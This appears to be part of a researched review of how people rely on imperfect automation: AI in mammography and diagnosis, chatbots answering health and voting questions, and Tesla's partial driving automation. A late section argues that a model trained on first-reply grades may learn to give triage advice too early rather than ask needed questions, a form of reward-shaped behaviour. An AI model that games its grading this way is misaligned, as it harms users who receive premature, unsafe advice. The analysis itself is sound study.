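Experiments with planted errors show what happens when AI advice is bad, but not whether a system does more good than harm overall. The best evidence on that comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that AI-supported screening in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

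Screening with AI could find more cancers overall and still miss some dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

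MASAI did not measure how often radiologists deferred to the software when it was wrong. But its results include any harm from such deference, at the error rate of a real product and with real patients. The programme's other benefits outweighed any such harm.

The trial covered one national programme and one AI system. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm), and it did not test how well radiologists read once they no longer have the software. The history of older products is a reason for caution about other systems. Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection before studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

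### When doctors do worse than their adviser

Radiologists often followed bad AI advice when reading mammograms, and doctors have also failed to benefit from good AI advice in general diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use conventional reference sources, and half also had GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

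The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The plausible effect ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 did not clearly save time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds a case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that could be due to chance. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test these explanations.

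Later trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes one that found a modest gain when doctors received patient information in stages. The paper adds that gains may depend on training in using AI or on a structured way of working with it.

In one study, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to some of the conversations and displayed possible diagnoses. With its help, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it. Their first choice was also right more often, but that gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. The comparison favoured the assistant, since doctors working without it could not look anything up, and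 the study has ties to the company that makes the assistant.

Even when AI helps doctors, they seldom do better with it than the AI does alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI by itself. It also notes that highly trained experts, including doctors, are the most inclined to override an algorithm.

Doctors may accept some bad advice and reject some good advice because checking it takes effort. In Sánchez's account, software that marks a spot on an image gives the doctor something easy to inspect. A chatbot's diagnosis is a conclusion, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. A doctor who cannot make that effort has to rely on something else, such as trust in the machine, which would lead to accepting its errors, or trust in a first impression, which would lead to rejecting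 good advice.

Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and no trial has tested it by varying how much effort checking takes. The NHS readers' results fit it fairly well, because the readers handled false marks better than missing ones. Earlier research summarized in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also fits it, having found that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. If the hypothesis is right, a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily help doctors much, because they would still struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

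### How far the experiments apply to ordinary practice

The large effects come from experiments under artificial conditions. Dratsch and colleagues used a simulated system that was wrong on 30% of the cases in the main test, and Lunit missed 35% of the cancers in a set that the researchers had chosen to include Lunit's errors. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. Such experiments show that wrong AI suggestions can mislead doctors, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

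Real systems can also have high error rates, and hospitals may not notice. Sánchez describes a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily detect these error rates.

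Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 23% of readings, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%.

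*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide among 20 trainee radiologists in Türkiye. The trainees read 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, trainees in their first three years chose the right next step 45.3% of the time, down from 77.3% when it was right. The scores of trainees who had completed a placement in breast radiology barely changed, at 89.3% and 90.7%.

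Despite these results, it is unclear whether experts are safe, because the NHS readers were also experienced and still missed many more cancers with the software. The type of error may matter, since the aneurysm readers only had to reject a mark in front of them and the trainees in Türkiye had a written description of each image. Neither group had to find something the AI had missed.

Doctors can also appear to defer to a wrong AI suggestion when they would have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich and colleagues had their assistant generate diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time. Doctors who didn't see it gave that answer 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for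 at most 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and with so few cases even that gap could be chance. Counting every shared mistake as automation bias would greatly exaggerate the problem.

In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. The researchers supplied the errors in most of these experiments, which suggests that over-reliance does not require a misaligned system. A chatbot's fluent, confident style could mislead doctors more than plain advice would, but Sánchez found no direct test of that.

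### Countermeasures

If AI systems stopped improving, hospitals could no longer wait for a lower error rate and would have to change how doctors use AI advice. The simplest proposal is for doctors to reach their own conclusion before they see the advice. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, teaches this to trainees and calls it the cheapest protection available. Sánchez also recommends it but says that nobody has evaluated its effect on diagnosis. If the doctors in the GPT-4 trial did worse than the model because they clung to their first ideas, committing to an answer early might lead doctors to reject more good advice.

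Researchers have tested explanations of the AI's output more often, with mixed results. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Heat maps showing which image areas led to the AI's output cut this to about 17%. But the simulated system in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also had a heat map, and most readers still followed its errors. Pesapane warns that a heat map shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

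Written explanations have a similar problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI help, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| GPT-4's output | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
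|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The last column shows that radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. Part of the gain with reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this difference, but had no significant advantage in another that was limited to cases where the model was equally right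 or wrong in every format.

Radiologists who saw the list of five were the most likely to adopt the model's first choice when it was wrong. Designers should be wary of this effect because such a list resembles the way doctors work and might seem to encourage an open mind. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found the same kind of inconsistency well beyond medicine. Some studies reported that information about a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias, and others found no effect.

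Dratsch suggested that systems should display a confidence level with their advice. None of the experiments here compared the same advice with and without a confidence figure, but several displayed numbers, and these did not prevent errors. The junior trainees in Türkiye saw an exact percentage for the risk of cancer and followed it when it was wrong. Lunit attaches a score to each area it marks, so a cancer it has not marked gets no score. Pesapane also points out that a score of 87 does not necessarily mean an 87% chance of cancer.

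The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of general training in AI and still did worse with flawed advice, which fits older evidence that instruction does not prevent automation bias. The course may still have reduced the harm, but every participant took it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Training in the medical task itself looks more promising, because the advanced trainees in Türkiye resisted bad estimates well. But they were also further into their careers and had not been randomly assigned to the breast radiology placement, so the training may not explain the difference.

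Developers can also choose which errors their software makes. Taib and colleagues recommend setting the software to miss fewer cancers, because readers seem better at dismissing a false mark than at finding an unmarked tumour. A lower threshold usually produces more false marks, though. In their study, readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none, so a more cautious setting could reduce the time savings that make the software attractive to a screening programme.

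## Health and voting questions from the public

Most people who ask a chatbot whether a headache is dangerous cannot check the answer the way a radiologist can check a machine's suggestion, by looking at the image again. A 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), found that 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider, which amounts to about one in eight American adults.

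### A trial with 1,298 people

The most informative study of this situation is the randomized trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

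The participants, all adults in the UK, played the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions directly.

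| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to at most about 48% of cases.

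The gap of about 60 percentage points between models and users in identifying conditions probably overstates the problem. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was relevant, which favours a model that lists several possibilities over a user who lists one or two. For the level of care, each answer had to be a single choice, and the average gap was about 12 points.

### Where the conversations broke down

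Some of the loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Several people limited what the model could usefully reply by asking narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress.

The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

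Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant said they trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

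In this trial, a system's error rate, *e*, depended on the user, although the error formula in the first section treats it as fixed. The models failed to name a relevant condition about 5% of the time when they had the full scenario and about 31% of the time when a member of the public described it. Even when a relevant condition came up, about half of users or more left it out of their answer. If users kept doing this, a model that always mentioned a relevant condition would still leave about half of them without one in their answer, which is close to the control group's result. Better medical knowledge alone would therefore have helped these users very little.

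### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are old. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool. The first independent safety evaluation of it appeared the next month, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the tool 60 written cases in 16 versions each. The tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

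The tool recognized classic emergencies such as stroke. It did worse on less obvious ones, and its advice shifted strongly towards less urgent care when symptoms were played down (Epocrates, *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, 2026). In one case of early respiratory failure, the tool described the danger in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait (DHInsights, 2026).

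Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that only four of the 60 cases were unambiguous emergencies. The 52% comes from testing 16 versions of each of those four, which produced 33 wrong answers out of 64. ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong in the basic version.

They also ran the basic versions of all 60 cases through six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same cases. Both rates are well above the 56% average for models alone in the 2024 trial, but the scales differ, and in 24 of the 60 cases either of two neighbouring levels of care counted as acceptable.

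The answer format mattered a great deal in some cases. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 tries when it could answer in its own words, but never when it had to reply with a letter from A to D. Across the 60 cases, however, free-text answers scored slightly worse than lettered ones, partly because they often advised the patient to check something before deciding, which is hard to place on a four-point scale.

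Hua and colleagues tested whether models ask for more information when they should. They revealed symptoms in stages and sorted each reply into one of four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. They tested 11 models, first with the patient's words alone and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Ten of the models did better with the instruction. But even then, only 33.5% of replies asked for more information when that was the right step. The instruction to be "action-oriented" may have discouraged some questions.

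One example shows how a reply can contain good advice and still be hard to use. A user says only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, tells them to sit down and drink water, lists more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, goes through the common causes, and only then asks the four questions the user needed first.

These results suggest that models have become better at judging a written case but still tend to advise too early. Because no members of the public took part, the results cannot show whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patient instead of human participants, the scores were higher and predicted real people's results weakly or not at all.

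### When and how to vote

AI products give some wrong answers about voting rules, which should be an easier subject because the answers are public and voters can check them on an official website. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In October's sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

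Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. One in three voting answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. For Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

NPR covered the test in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used the interface for software developers. The non-profit answered that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected that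 a separate experiment, in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models that are free to the public on voting questions about ten states. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% left out something a voter would need. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, but four of the other models did so only 61% to 66% of the time. All six did worse in Spanish, where 55% of answers overall were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the national rates may be better. They tested five of the models through the developers' interface.

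For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) requested guides for an address in every American county. The chatbots named no congressional district in 48% of more than 3,000 guides, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong, so about 11% of all the guides sent the voter to the wrong race. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, mainly because they usually named no district. Leaving out a district is safer than guessing one, but it helps a voter only if the chatbot says what is missing and where to find it. Most guides included a warning or a pointer to an official site, but often below a long and partly wrong answer.

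Companies could fix many of these errors even if AI ability plateaued. OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged to get official voting information from the organisation Democracy Works, although the Post still found significant errors. Amazon stopped its Alexa assistant from making voter guides after the newspaper contacted the company.

### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a larger study of news answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and Reuters (2025) reported that 81% had some problem.

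The 45% figure includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives rates of 31% for serious sourcing problems and 20% for major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The assessors worked for organisations that compete with these products for an audience and care about how their journalism is credited.

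An earlier BBC study, in February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of answers, DW reports. The later study covered many more countries and languages, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence of progress. The EBU said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU (2025)).

Tests from 2026 used other methods and had mixed results. In May, the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In August, chatbots did well on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The models in the voting study by de la Fuente and colleagues were also good at rejecting false claims, and none endorsed more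 than 4% of them. Chatbots may be better at rebutting a well-known falsehood than at giving the correct local deadline, perhaps because many fact-checkers have written about the falsehood, while the deadline appears only on a county website.

### Why passing an exam is not enough

Bean and colleagues compared the trial's results with the models' scores on 236 medical licensing exam questions, chosen to match the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

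Medical exam questions supply the relevant facts. Real patients may not know which symptoms matter, so a doctor interviews them to find out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this stage, which exam questions don't test, the "preformulation gap". For example, a model can correctly identify dangerous headaches in exam questions and still fail to ask a patient how suddenly a headache began.

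This is misalignment only if training or design rewarded the behaviour. Giving an outdated deadline is most likely incompetence, since the developer gains nothing from it. Giving advice too early is more likely to be misalignment. Suppose immediate advice is right 60% of the time, and advice after one good question is right 80% of the time. Someone who grades whole conversations will prefer the model that asks, but someone who grades only the first reply may see a question as a failure to answer. Training on first-reply grades like these would teach the model not to ask.

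Some tests do grade this way. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that in the ChatGPT Health evaluation, the tool was instructed to choose a level of care even if it would normally ask a question first. Training a model to do well on such a test would make it less likely to ask questions, much as tests with no penalty for errors encourage guessing.

None of these studies examined how the companies trained their models, so the explanation is unproven. Models may also be bad at the difficult task of working out which missing fact matters. The short instruction in Hua and colleagues' test improved most models without giving them any medical knowledge, so some of their errors came from default behaviour, which developers can change. The remaining errors could have either cause.

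Developers may also have a reason to make models too cautious, because a company is more likely to be blamed for a missed emergency than for an unnecessary trip to hospital. ChatGPT Health often overstated the urgency of non-urgent cases, which fits this explanation, but the 2024 trial found no clear sign of excess caution. Its participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, whether or not they used a chatbot.

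### What people would do without a chatbot

An error rate of 14% in voting advice may be no worse than that of the information voters would find by themselves. The voting tests cannot show whether this is true because they did not include people who searched the web or asked a neighbour. Velez, a researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters would spend hours on research at the county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended a web search over a chatbot, but the tools have since become more accurate.

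The medical trial did have a control group. Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with chatbots. Their results support this for naming a condition. For choosing a level of care, which matters more for safety, the 2024 chatbots made no measurable difference.

The result may not apply to everyone. The participants were healthy enough to complete an online study that paid £2.25, and the scenarios involved common conditions. Without a chatbot, some people would ignore a symptom because they can't afford a doctor or get an appointment. A study of Microsoft Copilot conversations, cited by Hua and colleagues, found that questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. For these users, the realistic alternative may be to guess or wait until morning, and a chatbot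 that is right 80% of the time could be an improvement if it asked the right questions.

People who search the web instead of asking a chatbot may now read AI-written text too. Two of the seven products in the voting test, AI Overviews and AI Mode, are part of Google Search, and de la Fuente and colleagues report that 60% of Americans read AI-generated summaries of search results. The Washington Post traced some of the chatbots' mistakes to voter-guide websites that appeared to be written by AI, and anyone searching the web could find the same sites. If researchers repeated the 2024 trial now, many people in the control group would probably use AI without choosing to.

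## Drivers who rely on partial automation

For about a decade, carmakers have sold systems that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. A driver whose car is heading for a stopped lorry has only seconds to react, whereas a patient who doubts a chatbot's answer has time to look it up. The record of these driving systems shows what happens when ordinary people have to supervise a machine that is usually right.

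Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car controls both its speed and its steering, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems, according to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles junctions and city streets but is still Level 2. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

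### Why watching is hard

Supervising a partially automated car can get harder as the car improves. Suppose a car meets something it can't handle once every 1,000 miles, and the driver fails to step in one time in 1,000. The car then crashes once every million miles. An improved version fails only once every 10,000 miles, but its driver, who may go months without needing to step in, misses one failure in 50. The improved car crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often. These numbers are invented, but Bainbridge's warning about monotonous displays is a reason to expect drivers to become somewhat less attentive.

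The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, studied people who used Volvo's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, on ordinary roads for a month. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that by the end they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

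In a study of Autopilot, fourteen people drove more than 12,000 miles with the system and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles, according to *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*. The drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. Quartz reports that first reminders rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%.

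Escalations fell because drivers had learned to satisfy the system's check quickly. The increase in reminders means they were failing the check more often, so the fall in escalations isn't evidence of better driving. The check was also a poor measure of attention, since about half of the alerts came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel, "then that's exactly what they'll do".

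Evidence on where drivers look is more mixed. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) cites a finding that the share of glances longer than two seconds was 425% higher with Autopilot than in manual driving, but also on-road research that found no significant difference in the average length of glances away from the road. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, notes that drivers were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse, and that drivers with instructions or a motive to watch the traffic can be more aware of it than manual drivers because they don't have to work the controls. Inattention is therefore not inevitable, although instructed volunteers in a study may be more careful than commuters who are used to the car.

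### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. It closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides them as follows.

| NHTSA's assessment | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
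|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully in use, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| The car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
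| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA tied the 467 crashes in the first three rows to the problem it was investigating. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. Some of the 131 crashes with too little information may also belong in this group.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 miles an hour covers more than 150 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In July 2023, for instance, a Tesla on a rural highway in Virginia hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry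 in time.

These percentages cover only drivers who crashed, not those who looked up and braked in time, so they don't measure how often Autopilot users stop watching. The analysis also has no comparison group of manual drivers, who cause crashes through inattention too.

In most of the fatal crashes NHTSA tied to Autopilot's design, neither the car nor the driver responded to something ahead. Sudden braking for no visible reason seems to have been less dangerous. NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into this problem in Teslas, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though it stressed that this did not rule out a defect. Drivers notice unnecessary braking at once, but the car may feel normal until impact when it has failed to detect a lorry.

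### How far design was to blame

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it checked drivers' attention only weakly while letting them use Autopilot very freely.

Part of the problem was that Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and then switched Autosteer off. Other makers' systems that NHTSA tested gave way to the driver and resumed afterwards. Tesla's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving and also confuse them, because the cruise control stayed on after Autosteer stopped, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 crashes of this type that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

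The name "Autopilot" may have added to the misunderstanding. NHTSA argued that it suggests the driver is not in control, while rivals use words such as "assist" or "team". This is plausible, but NHTSA did not test it by giving drivers the same system under two names. Drivers in the Volvo study also became disengaged while using a product called Pilot Assist, so a modest name is not enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla was not the only maker with weak safeguards. IIHS (2024) found that many makers' vehicles did not adequately check whether the driver was watching the road or ready to take control.

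Attention fell in cars of different makes, probably because drivers tend to relax. The cars' design affected how far it fell and whether anything restored it. Drivers in NHTSA's sample crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for engagement, so the car's monitoring system had classed their behaviour as supervision.

Failing to detect a lorry is incompetence, but the weak check on the driver's attention is closer to misalignment. Frequent warnings irritate customers, so a carmaker has a commercial reason to make the check lenient. An EVMagz headline quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that an FSD update allowed texting in some driving situations.

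### The recall and the crashes after it

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot and sent them a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes. The update enlarged warnings on some models, and it checked drivers' attention more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they were near traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. The update also offered a setting that turned off cruise control along with Autosteer, so that the car would slow noticeably if the driver accidentally overrode the steering.

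NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot recall remedy on the day it closed its main investigation. The new setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy" (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

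NHTSA also found 20 crashes of the three main types in updated Teslas, none with reported injuries, according to *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had counted 216 such crashes in the year to August 2023. The drop doesn't prove that the update worked, because the later count was preliminary, covered only a few months and left out cars that had not yet received the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update, which would allow a fair comparison, but does not appear to have published a conclusion. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not show how many drivers turned on the optional setting.

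### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A Florida jury had to divide the blame between McGee and Tesla.

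In August 2025 the jury found the driver mainly responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports an award of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page for *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the driver was mainly at fault. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot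 crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation.

The 33% is a judgment about one driver and an early version of Autopilot, so it isn't a general estimate of how much design contributes. The case does show that the company that designed the system can be held partly responsible even when the driver was obviously careless.

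### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigations of FSD raise a different problem, because a driver may be watching and still not know that the system needs help. One investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, which can blind FSD's cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) advanced the investigation to a later stage after nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor conditions or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

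In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) noted that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. To solve the first problem, the car has to detect its own failure early enough to warn the driver, which monitoring the driver's eyes would not do.

The other investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light, and at least some of these cars seem to have stopped first. Other cars changed lanes into oncoming traffic with little notice. NHTSA is asking whether such moves come too suddenly for a driver to supervise. If they do, even an attentive driver may be unable to prevent a crash.

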